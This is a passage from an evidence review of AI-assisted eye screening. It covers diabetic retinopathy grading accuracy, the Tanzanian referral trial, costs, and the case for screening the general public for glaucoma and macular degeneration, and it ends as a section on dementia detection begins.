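At the manufacturer's setting, the software missed 30% of cases, more than the ophthalmologists did. At the lowest cut-off, it found 62 more people with disease but also gave 335 more false positives. The middle setting gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. But a missed case can lead to sight loss, whereas a false positive in England takes up some of a grader's time, so a screening programme has good reason to choose a cut-off below the middle one. Macdonald and colleagues rightly call this a clinical decision, and the software's accuracy should be judged at the cut-off chosen.

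In the German study, the researchers also chose the cut-offs using the same patients they tested them on, which tends to overstate accuracy. A programme should choose its cut-off using one set of photographs, check it on another, and repeat the check when the manufacturer updates the software.

Six of the eight London systems had a second approved cut-off, intended to detect more severe disease. At this setting, they produced fewer false positives and detected less referable disease overall, but some remained highly sensitive to pre-proliferative and proliferative disease. A programme could use such a setting only if it accepted that some early macular damage would be found later. Criterion 5 requires an agreed cut-off, and England has not yet agreed one for any of these products, so the reviewers' rating of "met" is a little generous.

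### Photographs that nobody can grade

Eye photographs of patients with cataracts, small pupils or unsteady eyes are often blurred. Blur may hide disease, so good software should not grade these photographs as disease-free.

Human graders could not grade the photographs from 5,622 (2.8%) of the London visits. The published sensitivities with and without these visits imply that EyeArt flagged about 96% of them, while MONA flagged about 36% and cleared the rest as healthy. MONA may have been able to read some photographs that the graders could not, but this cannot be determined from the study. A programme that used MONA would need another way to identify patients whose photographs are ungradable.

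Software can also fail to give a result too often. IDx-DR gave no usable result for 473 of the 1,618 German patients, who had no drops to widen their pupils. Its 90% sensitivity applies only to the other 1,145. A clinic that referred everyone without a result as well as everyone who tested positive would refer about half of its patients instead of 29%. In live screening in Thailand, software rejected 8% to 39% of images for poor quality, according to Retinal Physician.

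Some studies report accuracy only for people whose photographs were good enough to grade. A clinic in Liberia tested a camera with built-in AI that needs neither eye drops nor an internet connection. Among people with at least one gradable eye, it had 90.9% sensitivity and 99.7% specificity (*Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*). Despite the high specificity, only 71% of positive results were correct, which implies that about 1 in 100 people with a gradable eye had referable disease.

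### Software alone and the whole pathway

These figures all describe the software alone, but a patient in England would get a result from both the software and the people who read the images after it. Scotland's software shows the difference most clearly. Fleming and colleagues (2024) tested it on 743 images, most of them showing disease and many chosen because they were difficult. Alone, the software found 542 of the 583 abnormal or ungradable images and wrongly flagged 61 of the 160 healthy ones. After up to three levels of human grading, the full pathway found 541 and wrongly flagged 16.

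The human graders removed three-quarters of the false positives and kept almost all the true positives. They could not recover the 41 abnormal images that the software had cleared, because nobody looked at those again. This is why the UK National Screening Committee's reviewers put sensitivity first. The test is the best evidence for the common argument that poor specificity does little harm as long as people check the positives, but it was small, and its deliberately difficult images do not resemble those seen in routine screening.

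The first problem with that argument is the amount of checking second graders would have to do. Judging by the final grades in London, they now check about 410 of every 1,000 visits. If software replaced the primary graders and people rechecked a tenth of the visits it cleared, second graders would check about 300 with MONA, 540 with EyeArt and 760 with NEC. Total human work would fall in every case, but with NEC the second graders would have nearly twice as much work as today. Using the software as a filter before the primary graders avoids this, and the reviewers suggested that role for systems with low specificity.

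Macdonald and colleagues warned that anchoring bias could lower second graders' specificity when software has already picked out the photographs. With EyeArt as first reader, 350 of every 1,000 people would be false positives. If second graders wrongly upheld 5% of these, about 17 people would go forward as referable in addition to the 118 who should. A referral outcome grader would still check them before any hospital appointment.

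Hiding the software's answer from the second grader would have limited benefit, because EyeArt would have flagged about nine in ten of the photographs the grader sees, so the grader could guess the answer. The reviewers proposed sending more of the cleared photographs for checking as a temporary safety measure. This would also make the grader's guess less reliable.

If three-quarters of the flagged photographs turn out not to need a referral, a tired grader may also start to dismiss them too quickly. Human graders already miss between 2% and 4% of referable cases, according to research that Rudnicka and colleagues cite. At that rate, they would miss between two and five of the 118 people whom EyeArt correctly flagged, compared with the two whom the software missed. In the pathway proposed for England, no arbitrator would review the graders' decisions, so the software and grader together could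 have a lower sensitivity than the software alone.

In a programme in Navarre, Spain, the effect of AI software depended on which GP read the photograph after it. Pinto and colleagues (2025) studied four GPs who saw the software's suggestion before they looked at each photograph. When the software suggested no referral, all four nearly always agreed with it. When it suggested referral, agreement ranged from 0.23 for one GP to 0.87 for another, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The software was an in-house product, and the comparison cannot show which GP was right.

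So the argument that poor specificity is harmless holds only if there are enough second graders, they keep judging independently, and someone checks the positives before patients are told. It fails where software is the only reader, because EyeArt would wrongly tell 350 of every 1,000 people to see a specialist. None of the seven studies ran the same patients' photographs through both the current English pathway and the proposed one and compared the final grades, so the accuracy of the proposed pathway is still an estimate.

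## Does AI-supported diabetic eye screening prevent sight loss?

Nobody has shown that AI-supported diabetic eye screening prevents sight loss. Researchers have shown that when software gives a result on the spot, more people have their eyes photographed and more go on to see a specialist. Most of that evidence comes from places where few people had been getting their eyes checked or keeping referral appointments. Reviewers for the UK National Screening Committee looked for studies in the UK and similar countries that compared the vision of patients screened with and without AI, and found none.

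### The steps between an invitation and a saved eye

Screening can save a person's sight only if they attend, the photograph is readable, and the grader or software recognises the damage. The patient must then go to the eye clinic, and the clinic must offer a treatment that works, so losses at each step compound.

Suppose 1,000 people in England have undiagnosed referable retinopathy. In 2017–18, 82.7% of people invited to screening attended, according to Retinal Physician, so about 827 of the 1,000 would attend. London's primary graders found 94.6% of referable cases, so they would find 782 of these people. EyeArt, at 98.2%, would find 812. If attendance rose to 90%, the same graders would find 851. The real figures are probably lower, because people who skip screening may well have more disease than those who attend.

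In northern Tanzania, screening lost the most patients after referral. From 2010 to 2020, a mobile team photographed people with diabetes at clinics across the Kilimanjaro region, and a trainee eye doctor graded the pictures some weeks later. Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues (2024) report in *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* that only 42% of the people referred to the eye hospital went, so even perfect grading would have done little for the other 58%.

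### What screening achieved before AI

The evidence that treatment works comes mainly from two large American trials of laser treatment. The Diabetic Retinopathy Study, which began in the early 1970s, enrolled more than 1,700 people with proliferative or severe earlier-stage disease who could still see fairly well. Doctors treated one randomly chosen eye of each patient and left the other untreated. After two years, about 16% of the untreated eyes had severe vision loss, compared with 6% of the treated eyes. The Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study then tested laser treatment for swelling at the macula. After three years, 24% of the eyes whose treatment was delayed had lost substantial vision, compared with 12% of the eyes treated immediately.

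Laser treatment rarely restores lost sight, and heavy treatment can reduce side and night vision. It is therefore most useful while patients still see well, when they have little reason to visit a doctor. This is the reason for screening, and it satisfies criterion 9, on treatment before symptoms.

Cleland and colleagues cite an estimate that early detection and timely treatment can prevent blindness in 95% of people with sight-threatening retinopathy. The estimate applies to people who get the treatment, so it is a poor guide to how much blindness a service prevents when more than half of the referred patients never arrive.

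England started its national diabetic eye screening programme in 2003 without first testing screening itself in a randomised trial, and the evidence for the programme as a whole is a comparison over time. In 1999–2000 diabetic eye disease was the most common cause of certified blindness among working-age adults in England and Wales, accounting for about 18% of cases. By 2009–10 it was the second most common, at 14.4%. It had previously been the leading cause for at least five decades, according to Retinal Physician.

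That comparison has several weaknesses. The programme took about five years to reach the whole country, so it had little time to affect the 2009–10 figures. Doctors were also treating blood sugar and blood pressure more aggressively, which slows retinopathy with or without screening. Diabetic eye disease's share of certificates can fall because other causes grow, as inherited retinal disease did. Certification is voluntary, so the counts miss some people. However, the number of people with diabetes was rising fast, which should have increased diabetic blindness.

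Together, the laser trials and the fall in certified blindness are good evidence that screening saves sight, and few specialists dispute this. But neither is enough to determine how much of the fall was due to screening.

### The Tanzanian trial

The best evidence on AI comes from the randomised trial in Tanzania, whose results the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine announced in *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (October 2026). The researchers recruited 2,378 adults at diabetes clinics in 24 hospitals. They excluded anyone who was already attending the eye clinic or had had a diabetic eye examination in the past year.

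Everyone received eye drops and had two photographs taken of each eye. In the standard group, staff took the photographs on a laptop to the Kilimanjaro Christian Medical Centre, where a trainee eye doctor graded them. Patients got their results by phone or text message, typically two to four weeks after screening. In the AI group, software called SELENA+ graded the photographs immediately, and a health worker gave the patient the result in person.

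Health workers used the same counselling script in both groups. It explained what retinopathy is, how it can cause sight loss, how referral works, and that safe and effective treatment exists. In 300 earlier interviews, patients who understood that the disease was treatable and knew where the hospital was were more likely to have gone there.

Graders from the English programme later read all the photographs without seeing anyone else's grades, and their reading determined who truly had referable disease. The main results, as ICEH, the London centre that helped run the trial, gives them, were:

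| Among people with referable disease | AI group | Standard group |
|---|---|---|
| Attended the specialist clinic within eight weeks | 35.9% | 18.2% |
| Average time from screening to attendance, for those who went | 10.9 days | 36.9 days |

AI-supported screening brought one more person to the clinic for about every six who had referable disease. A near doubling is unlikely to be due to chance in a trial of this size. The design was also sound, as the assistant who recorded attendance did not know which group a patient was in, and charities funded the study.

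The 35.9% and 18.2% are shares of everyone with referable disease, including people whom the software or the trainee doctor missed, according to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (2023). Missed patients would have had no reason to go. If the software caught 90% of cases and the trainees 60%, attendance among the people told to go would be about 40% and 30%, and much of the gap between 35.9% and 18.2% would come from better grading. These detection rates are hypothetical, but Cleland and colleagues said before the trial that the trainees' accuracy was unknown and their quality control limited.

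The eight-week limit also favours the AI group a little. Patients in that group had all eight weeks to travel to the hospital, while those in the standard group had four to six weeks left once they got their results. Cleland and colleagues rejected a shorter limit for this reason. Some patients in the standard group may have gone in the third month, and the main result would count them as not attending.

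Nearly two-thirds of people with referable disease in the AI group still did not reach the clinic in time. The hospital could provide laser treatment and eye injections, but not everyone who came needed them. The definition of referable disease included ungradable photographs and early macular damage that may only need monitoring. The researchers planned to count first treatments in each group, but said in advance that the trial was too small to show whether AI increased treatment or improved vision.

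### Earlier trials and the pooled estimate

The RAIDERS trial in Rwanda was one of two smaller randomised trials that came first. It used AI to screen 827 people in 2021, 275 of whom needed a referral, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*. The researchers randomly assigned these 275 people to receive either the AI result immediately or a referral message three to five days later, after a human had graded their photographs. About 52% of the first group and 40% of the second went to their appointment, a difference that was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048).

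In the ACCESS trial, at an American clinic for young people with diabetes, everyone offered AI screening during a clinic visit completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of those told to see an eye specialist in the usual way. The difference was due more to convenience than to the software, since the AI examination was a photograph taken during the visit.

In *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026) pooled these two trials with four weaker studies. Their search ended in February 2025, before the Tanzanian results.

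| Study | People referred (AI / comparison) | What the comparison group had | Kept the referral (AI / comparison) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, young people (ACCESS, randomised) | 25 / 83 | Routine referral of everyone with diabetes | 64% / 22% |
| Rwanda (RAIDERS, randomised) | 136 / 139 | Referral advice three to five days later | 52% / 40% |
| China, two successive periods | 144 / 154 | Human grading | 78% / 58% |
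| United States, adults, against past patients | 92 / 974 | Routine referral of everyone with diabetes | 55% / 19% |
| California, before and after AI | 279 / 117 | Remote grading by a specialist | 36% / 12% |
| Thailand, alternate weeks | 129 / 175 | Grading led by nurses | 89% / 71% |

On average, people in the AI pathways were 1.89 times as likely to attend a referral appointment (confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). The ratio in Tanzania was similar, at 1.97. Leigh and colleagues rated the evidence as low certainty, partly because the studies' results varied so much. About 92% of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance, so the average does not describe any particular clinic well.

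The two studies with the largest gains compared unlike groups. Only people with a positive result were referred in the AI group, whereas everyone with diabetes was referred in the comparison group, and most of them had no particular reason to worry. It is therefore unsurprising that 64% of young people attended after a positive test, compared with 22% for a routine check. Higher attendance is a real advantage of testing people first, but human graders could do that testing too.

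Leigh and colleagues also misstate the benefit when they write that one more patient completes a referral for roughly every four screened. Their figures are for patients *referred*. If 12% of people screened have referable disease, as in London, it would take about 35 people screened to gain one more completed referral. Leigh and colleagues give two attendance figures for the Thai comparison group, 70.9% and 77.3%, and describe the gain as not statistically significant when they use the higher one.

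### Software, a same-day result or a conversation?

RAIDERS comes closest to isolating the effect of faster results. The software had selected everyone in the trial, so the main difference between the groups was whether patients got their results immediately or some days later. Getting them immediately improved the outcome by about 12 percentage points.

The Tanzanian figures on time suggest the same thing. Patients in the standard group who attended hospital did so an average of 36.9 days after screening, but they had waited two to four weeks for their results. That leaves 9 to 23 days between getting the result and reaching the hospital, compared with 10.9 days in the AI group. Much of the difference in speed may therefore be the time the photographs spent waiting for a grader.

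In the Californian clinics, when the software could not read a photograph, a human graded it and the patient got the result up to a week later. Within 90 days, 11.7% of these patients came to the university eye clinic, compared with 35.5% of those who got an immediate AI result and 12.0% of patients before the clinics used AI. The comparison is rough because people with unreadable photographs differ from other patients, and the researchers could not track everyone who saw an eye doctor elsewhere.

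Leigh and colleagues acknowledge that a trained person beside the camera could also give a same-day result, but Tanzania does not have enough such people to put one in every diabetes clinic. So AI seems to have made same-day results practical, while the results and the counselling seem to have brought the patients in. RAIDERS suggests that a fast result helps even without added counselling, but none of the trials compared same-day results from software with same-day results from a person, or measured how much counselling adds to a fast result.

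The pathway proposed for England keeps human graders after the software, so patients would not get a same-day result. The gains in Tanzania and Rwanda are therefore a poor guide to what English patients could expect.

### Why the clinical criterion was not met

For criterion 11, the UK National Screening Committee's reviewers found no randomised trials from the UK or similar countries that compared AI-led grading with fully human grading. Their remaining evidence was the four before-and-after studies from the United States and Spain.

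Three of them measured how many people with diabetes had a yearly eye check:

- At seven clinics around San Francisco the share rose from 67.2% to 74.8% a year after AI arrived, and to 78.1% after two. There were no comparison clinics, and the "before" period ran through the worst of the pandemic.
- At Johns Hopkins Medicine in Maryland, the share rose by 7.6 percentage points more between 2019 and 2021 at sites that adopted AI than at sites that did not. Among Black patients it rose by 12.2 points at the AI sites and fell by 0.6 at the others.
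- In rural Maine, patients at one practice were slightly less likely to have an eye check than those at a neighbouring practice. About two and a half years after the first practice adopted AI, the odds were 2.8 times as high as at its neighbour.

The Johns Hopkins study is the strongest because it had a comparison group and adjusted for differences between patients. But sites were not randomly assigned to AI, and clinics that start with low rates tend to improve anyway.

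These gains may have come from the extra screening capacity that AI gave ordinary clinics. England already invites everyone with diabetes to screening and photographs those who come, so software that reads the photographs would not by itself bring in anyone new. The reviewers reached the same conclusion.

The Spanish study took place within an existing screening programme in Navarre. After GPs began to see the software's suggestion, they sent 13.3% fewer patients to an ophthalmologist for a second reading, but the share of all screened patients whom ophthalmologists called in for an examination rose from 3.1% to 4.7%. The reviewers thought this suggested that GPs had become better at picking the right patients. A change in the patients could also explain the result, because the study compared 2018–19 with 2022–23 and had no control group.

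In a later Johns Hopkins study, African American patients with diabetes were more likely to be referred for an eye examination if an AI tool had screened them (Johns Hopkins Medicine, *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities*, 2026). The researchers called the findings exploratory, and several more steps must follow a referral before it can preserve sight.

### Costs

Criterion 14 was not met because the reviewers found no UK study of the cost-effectiveness of AI grading published since 2020. The committee's 2021 review had found five older ones, covering three early systems. In those studies, the software was generally cheaper than human graders but slightly less effective.

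If AI screening is cheaper but slightly worse, its value depends on how much worse it is. Retinal Physician estimates that it could save the NHS £8 million to £10 million a year, or about £4 for each of the 2.2 million people screened. That is £400,000 per 100,000 people, which is worth 16 years of good health if the NHS values each year at £25,000. If going blind is equivalent to losing three years of good health, which is a guess, about five extra cases of blindness per 100,000 people screened would cancel the gain. A small saving per person therefore cannot justify many missed cases of severe disease.

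The saving is uncertain and depends on the price of the licence, the cost of connecting the software to England's two IT systems, and the number of healthy eyes that second graders have to check. That number varies more than threefold between products.

In Singapore's programme, SELENA+ sorts the photographs first, and human graders then check the positive ones. In a 2020 model, this arrangement cost 62 US dollars per patient per year, compared with 77 for human grading and 66 for software alone. Software alone cost more than the combination because false positives that no human corrected led to unnecessary specialist visits. The saving of about 20% over human grading depends on Singapore's wages and clinic prices, so the same saving cannot be assumed for England.

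Studies that go beyond the cost of grading usually rely on a Markov model, which sorts an imaginary population into states such as no retinopathy, sight-threatening disease and blindness, then moves people between them each year using assumed probabilities. Leigh and colleagues warn that researchers have little real-world data for many of these assumptions, including how many patients attend follow-up appointments. This could badly distort the results in a place like Kilimanjaro, where only 18.2% of patients with referable disease reached the clinic within eight weeks of ordinary screening. A model that assumed they all did would overstate the benefit of ordinary screening more than fivefold. The Tanzanian team planned its own model and can use the attendance it measured.

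### Is accuracy enough?

Some would say that England already has enough evidence of benefit. Laser treatment and injections work, the programme already delivers them, and software that finds the same disease in the same people should lead to the same treatment. Health services often judge new tests this way when they already treat the disease. This approach also avoids a trial that might be impossible to run. If 1 in 1,000 people screened today went on to lose their sight within a few years, a trial would need about 78,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5 in 1,000. If blindness were ten times rarer, it would need about 780,000 in each group. The results would take years because retinopathy progresses slowly.

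The UK National Screening Committee's reviewers rated criterion 11 as not met, but they wrote that a trial measuring vision might be too small to detect a difference, and that comparing the accuracy of software and human graders "might be a reasonable compromise".

Outcomes need measuring because accuracy is only one step among several. For example, the way human graders who give a second reading react to the software can change which patients reach hospital, even if the software performs exactly as it did in the laboratory. The software may also miss different patients than a human would. Changing the test can also alter what patients do, as it did for the better in the Tanzanian trial.

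The first position is more persuasive for England, provided that it refers to the accuracy of the whole pathway and not the software alone. Nobody has measured the whole pathway's accuracy yet. Blindness is too rare and develops too slowly to wait for, but the programme could count patients who are found to have proliferative disease soon after the software cleared them, and measure the time from photograph to treatment. It could then detect serious failures long before they showed up in blindness figures.

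A health ministry cannot rely on the same argument if it has no established screening programme whose benefit the software could maintain. Its patients may also live a day's journey from the nearest laser treatment. Studies in these settings should at least measure how many people receive treatment.

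## Should AI screen the general public for glaucoma and other eye disease?

The evidence does not yet support using AI to screen every adult's eyes, mainly because no randomised trial has shown that it would save sight. Adults without diabetes have no established screening programme to which the software could be added, so a new programme would have to meet all twenty UK NSC criteria. The disease would also be less common. Fewer than 2% of adults over 40 have undiagnosed glaucoma, the most likely target, whereas about 12% of the London screening visits had referable retinopathy.

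### Glaucoma and why people miss it

Glaucoma is a group of diseases that gradually damage the optic nerve, which carries signals from the eye to the brain. Open-angle glaucoma is the most common kind in Europe. Fluid pressure inside the eye contributes to the damage, although many people with glaucoma have normal pressure. Drops, laser treatment or surgery can lower the pressure and slow the disease, but lost vision does not come back.

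Glaucoma damage is painless and often begins away from the centre of the visual field, where the other eye can compensate. Serious visual impairment takes years or even one to two decades to develop in most patients, according to *Primary Open-Angle Glaucoma* (2022) from the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel that advises American doctors on prevention. Until then, people usually learn they have glaucoma only if someone examines their eyes for another reason.

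Specialists often say that half of all glaucoma cases are undiagnosed. Stuart and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence of Glaucoma in Europe and Projections to 2050*, pooled 14 studies of 55,415 people aged 40 and over and found that 56% of cases were undiagnosed, and more than 80% in people under 55. The British figure may be lower. Chan, Broadway and colleagues (2017), in *Glaucoma and intraocular pressure in EPIC-Norfolk Eye Study*, examined 8,623 people aged 48 to 92 and found that a third of those with glaucoma were undiagnosed. Free NHS sight tests for people over 60 may help explain the lower share, but the participants were volunteers from less deprived areas, so the national share is probably higher than a third.

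### How software reads the optic nerve

Nerve fibres leave the eye at the optic disc, a pale circle clearly visible in a retinal photograph. The disc has a hollow in the middle, called the cup. As glaucoma kills nerve fibres, the rim around the cup thins and the cup grows. Some software outlines the cup and disc and measures the ratio of their sizes. Other systems learn from labelled photographs and return a risk score. Detecting glaucoma from a photograph is harder than spotting a haemorrhage because healthy discs vary widely, and a large disc naturally has a large cup.

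Software does best on selected photographs and patients:

| Test | Sensitivity | Specificity | Predictive value if 1.7% have undiagnosed glaucoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 48 studies pooled | 92% | 93% | 19% |
| AI on a smartphone camera, Indian glaucoma clinic | 91% | 94% | 21% |
| Japanese AI, initial testing | 94% | 95% | 24% |
| Japanese AI, real-world testing | 81% | 91% | 14% |
| AI in Lisbon primary care | 78% | 95% | 21% |
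| Specialists reading the Lisbon photographs | 75% | 91% | 13% |

The pooled figures come from a review cited in *Progress in the Synthesis of Evidence in Glaucoma*. In *Evaluating real-world performance of an automated offline glaucoma AI*, Senthil, Rao and colleagues (2025) tested the smartphone system on patients of a specialist clinic, where the disease is easier to see than in the community. Several of the researchers worked for the manufacturer. *A hybrid multi model artificial intelligence approach for glaucoma screening* (Sharma, Takahashi and colleagues, 2025) describes the Japanese system, which combines six small models, some of which look for specific signs such as haemorrhages on the optic disc. In real-world testing, the model that sorted photographs into glaucoma and no glaucoma found only 57% of cases on its own.

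The Lisbon study is the closest to real screening. Lima-Cabrita, Wehbi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based glaucoma screening in primary care*, invited 1,038 people aged 55 to 65, and 671 came. The software flagged 66 of them. Six glaucoma specialists, working in pairs, flagged 118 from the same photographs. The pairs disagreed about 203 people, and a third specialist decided those cases, so experts also struggle with this task.

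The 78% sensitivity is probably an overestimate. Only people flagged by the software, the specialists or a high pressure reading had a visual field test, which maps what a person can see around a fixed point. The researchers counted the other 512 as free of glaucoma. If 2% of them had it, the software's sensitivity would be 62%.

### 100,000 adults over 40

In the Lisbon study, 53% of the software's positive results were correct, but 6% of participants had glaucoma, and 22 of the 40 cases met only the looser of the study's two definitions of the disease. In Europe, about 3% of people aged 40 and over have glaucoma and 56% of them don't know it, so about 1.7% have undiagnosed glaucoma.

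Among 100,000 such adults, 1,700 would have undiagnosed glaucoma. At the Lisbon accuracy, the software would find 1,326 of them and miss 374. It would also flag 4,915 people without glaucoma, so 21% of its positive results would be correct. If 1.4% had undiagnosed glaucoma, as the Norfolk figures imply, 18% would be correct. For half of the positive results to be correct, specificity would have to reach about 98.7% with no loss of sensitivity.

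This is still much better than measuring eye pressure, the traditional quick test. In Norfolk, a pressure above 21 units, the usual upper limit of normal, detected only 30% of people with glaucoma and wrongly flagged 13% of the others.

### Glaucoma suspects

A grader can usually rule out a false positive for retinopathy by looking at the photograph, but in glaucoma a specialist often cannot tell whether an unusual optic disc is an early sign of disease or normal for that person. The patient becomes a "glaucoma suspect" and returns for repeated pressure checks, scans and visual field tests. In Lisbon, 72 people had a hospital assessment after the software or the pressure reading flagged them; 34 had glaucoma and 7 had some signs of it but not enough for a diagnosis. Among another 45 people flagged only by specialists, 17 had similarly inconclusive signs.

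In Norfolk, 607 people had suspected glaucoma, five for every undiagnosed case. Another 863 had raised eye pressure but a healthy optic nerve. Software that reads only photographs should clear most of the people with raised pressure, an advantage over pressure testing, but it is likely to flag many of those with suspected glaucoma. Chan and colleagues noted that many people in both groups remain under observation for up to five years. Glaucoma already accounts for 20–25% of hospital eye outpatient activity in the UK, according to The Ophthalmologist's *Rethinking UK Glaucoma Care* (2026).

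Even confirmed glaucoma may never affect a patient's life. Ekström and Carlsson (2024), in *Incidence of blindness in open-angle glaucoma in Sweden*, followed 354 newly diagnosed patients, some from as early as 1979. By 2023, 33 (9.3%) had gone blind in both eyes from glaucoma. This figure is not the risk without treatment, and it excludes serious sight loss short of blindness. But three-quarters of the cases in Lisbon were mild, and people diagnosed that early, especially in old age, may well die before the disease affects them. Screening would therefore cause a lot of overdiagnosis, and treatment often means daily eye drops for life.

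### The official positions

The UK National Screening Committee advises against screening adults for glaucoma. Its *Screening for Glaucoma* (2019) found only six relevant accuracy studies, all relatively small, no agreed test or cut-off, and no randomised trials of screening. It therefore rated criteria 4 (a validated test), 11 (trial evidence) and 13 (benefits that outweigh harms) as not met. The review is older than most of the AI research, and the committee's website still gives 2022 to 2023 as the date for the next one.

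The US Preventive Services Task Force was less negative in 2022, concluding that the evidence was insufficient to recommend for or against screening. It accepted that some tests were reasonably accurate. Optical coherence tomography, a scan that measures the thickness of the nerve fibre layer, had 79% sensitivity and 92% specificity in 15 pooled studies. It also accepted that treatment slows the disease. In seven trials, drops cut the risk of progression by about a third, or 4.8 percentage points. But progression in those trials meant changes in the nerve or visual field, and the task force found too little evidence that preventing such changes helps people see and function in daily life.

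That is a demanding standard for a disease that develops over decades. The trials were short, and the task force acknowledged that patients notice changes in their vision only very late. The Royal College of Ophthalmologists agreed with the British recommendation but objected to a statement in the consultation that no good evidence showed treatment to be better than none. The lack of screening trials is a stronger reason for caution. The task force found only one, in 616 frail people with an average age of 81. After a year, the people who were screened had no better vision than those who were not, and they had more falls, for unknown reasons.

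### What happened in Malmö

The best evidence in favour of glaucoma screening comes from Sweden. Between 1992 and 1997, doctors in Malmö invited 42,497 people to be screened, and 32,918 came. Aspberg, Heijl and Bengtsson (2021), in *Screening for open-angle glaucoma and its effect on blindness*, searched hospital records up to the end of 2017. Glaucoma had blinded 0.17% of the screened people in both eyes, against an estimated 0.32% of similar people who were not screened (risk ratio 0.52, confidence interval 0.32 to 0.84). About 670 people had to be screened to prevent one case of blindness.

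However, the study did not randomly assign people to screening. The researchers drew their comparison group from patients at the hospital and adjusted for differences between people who accept a screening invitation and those who don't. If the adjustment was incomplete, some of the apparent benefit is due to those differences rather than to screening.

A randomised trial could settle this, but the result might take 20 years. To detect a fall from 0.32% to 0.17% with 80% power, it would need about 17,000 people in each group, roughly half as many as Malmö screened, plus an allowance for those who decline. The AI trials under way are more modest. The main Portuguese trial, which includes the Lisbon study, will compare referral decisions with those of a reading centre. A protocol by Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describes a planned trial in China of a community model's accuracy and cost.

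Without trials, planners have to rely on economic models, which disagree. In *The Cost-Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Population-Wide Screening Program*, Boverhof, Corro Ramos and colleagues modelled photographing the eyes of Dutch people aged 50 to 75 every five years. They assumed that half would attend and that 60% of those referred would see a doctor, so each round would bring only about a quarter of undiagnosed cases to a doctor. They estimated that each year of good health gained would cost €19,311, with a 51% chance that the cost would fall below the €20,000 threshold.

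The Lisbon team's model is far more optimistic, but it is hard to believe. It gives a gain of 0.222 years of good health, compared with the Dutch gain of 0.014 years per person invited. The Lisbon gain is the same whether 1% or 10% of people have glaucoma. If that is the gain per person screened, each person with glaucoma at 1% prevalence would gain 22 years of good health within ten years, which is impossible.

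### Age-related macular degeneration

Age-related macular degeneration damages the macula, the centre of the retina. In the early and intermediate stages, yellowish deposits build up under the macula and most people see normally. In the late stage, either patches of cells die (the dry form) or new vessels leak (the wet form). Injections into the eye can preserve sight in the wet form if they start soon after the leak begins. No treatment restores sight in the dry form. A large American trial found that, in people with intermediate disease, high-dose vitamins and zinc cut the five-year risk of reaching the late stage from 28% to 20%.

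Software can recognise the deposits in a photograph, but the stage that most needs treatment develops quickly. Suppose a leak is visible for three months before the person notices that straight lines look bent. A photograph every two years would catch one leak in eight before the person noticed. Glaucoma is detectable for about ten years before doctors would normally diagnose it, so a photograph every five years gives two chances to find it early.

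The main benefit of finding macular degeneration early is therefore that people can get advice. Those at high risk can stop smoking, consider supplements, check each eye at home and learn to seek help within days if their sight changes. Opticians can already give this advice, and nobody has shown that a national programme would give it better. The US Preventive Services Task Force also considers the evidence on general eyesight testing for older people insufficient.

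### Several diseases in one photograph

Once someone's eye has been photographed, checking the image for another disease takes little extra time. In Lisbon, adding a glaucoma check to a diabetic screening visit took two more minutes. The charity Orbis International gives eye workers in poorer countries free access to Cybersight AI, which checks a single image for diabetic retinopathy, glaucoma and macular disease, according to *Early Detection of Glaucoma and Diabetic Retinopathy in Low-Resource Settings*. Researchers are also trying to detect signs of dementia in retinal photographs.

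False positives add up across diseases. If software checks for ten diseases with 95% specificity for each, and its errors are independent, 40% of healthy people will have at least one false positive. If the same blurred photographs cause false positives on every check, the share could be as low as 5%. The actual share lies between these figures. To keep it at 5% with independent errors, each check would need 99.5% specificity.

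The rarer the disease, the larger the share of positive results that are false. For a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, only about 1.5% of positive results would be correct if the check were as accurate as the one in Lisbon. An overall accuracy figure for "any abnormality" can hide this because it mostly reflects the common diseases. A programme should switch on only the checks for diseases that it could justify screening for separately, each with its own cut-off. It should also tell people which diseases the software did not look for.

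The Royal College of Ophthalmologists suggested in 2019 that the most likely route to glaucoma screening with AI was through diabetic eye screening, whose photographs already show the optic nerve. This would require little practical change because the cameras and invitations are already in place. But it would need substantial evidence of its own, because the benefit of treating retinopathy cannot justify screening for glaucoma.

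### Opticians and places without eye specialists

AI checks at opticians would be case-finding, since the customers have chosen to come. The optician can do a second test during the same visit. Suppose everyone flagged among the 100,000 adults had a visual field test with 87% sensitivity and 82% specificity, the task force's pooled figures. If the errors were independent, referrals would fall from 6,241 to about 2,040, and 57% of them would be correct instead of 21%. The two tests together would find 68% of the undiagnosed cases.

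The gain for Britain may be smaller than this because, according to the College of Optometrists, its members already check eye pressure, the optic nerve and the visual field when looking for glaucoma. *Performance of a Deep Learning System and Performance of Optometrists* compared the two on British photographs and found both limited when they had only the photograph, but it did not test them together. AI at the optician also would not help people who never go to one.

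In much of the world, people have no access to an optician. The undetected share of glaucoma reaches 94% in Africa, according to an analysis reported by the American Academy of Ophthalmology. A moderately accurate test is more useful where people would otherwise have no test. Treatment also need not mean lifelong drops, since laser treatment worked as well as drops over three years in a trial of 718 patients.

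As in Tanzania, the difficulty comes after the photograph is taken. Udenia, Gupta and colleagues (2026), writing from New Delhi in *From Algorithm to Care*, warn of poor images, unnecessary referrals and patients who never complete the referral. A modelling study of India, *Seizing the silent vision loss*, did not find population screening cost-effective, even with AI doing part of the work.

A poorer country could set a high cut-off to look only for advanced glaucoma, which is easier to see and more likely to cause blindness soon. The Lisbon results give this idea some support, since the software flagged all 16 eyes diagnosed with moderate or worse glaucoma and the 12 affected eyes it missed were all at an early stage. A stricter cut-off might miss some of the 16, but it would send fewer people with suspected glaucoma to hospitals that have no capacity to monitor them.

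## Can AI detect dementia in people who have not sought help?

AI tools can identify groups of older people in which undiagnosed dementia seems much more common than usual, but nobody has yet shown that a tool can identify individual cases accurately enough for a national screening programme. The most promising results come from a drawing test in Singapore, because its developers tested it on people living in the community. Researchers have tested most other tools on clinic patients, small samples or incomplete records.

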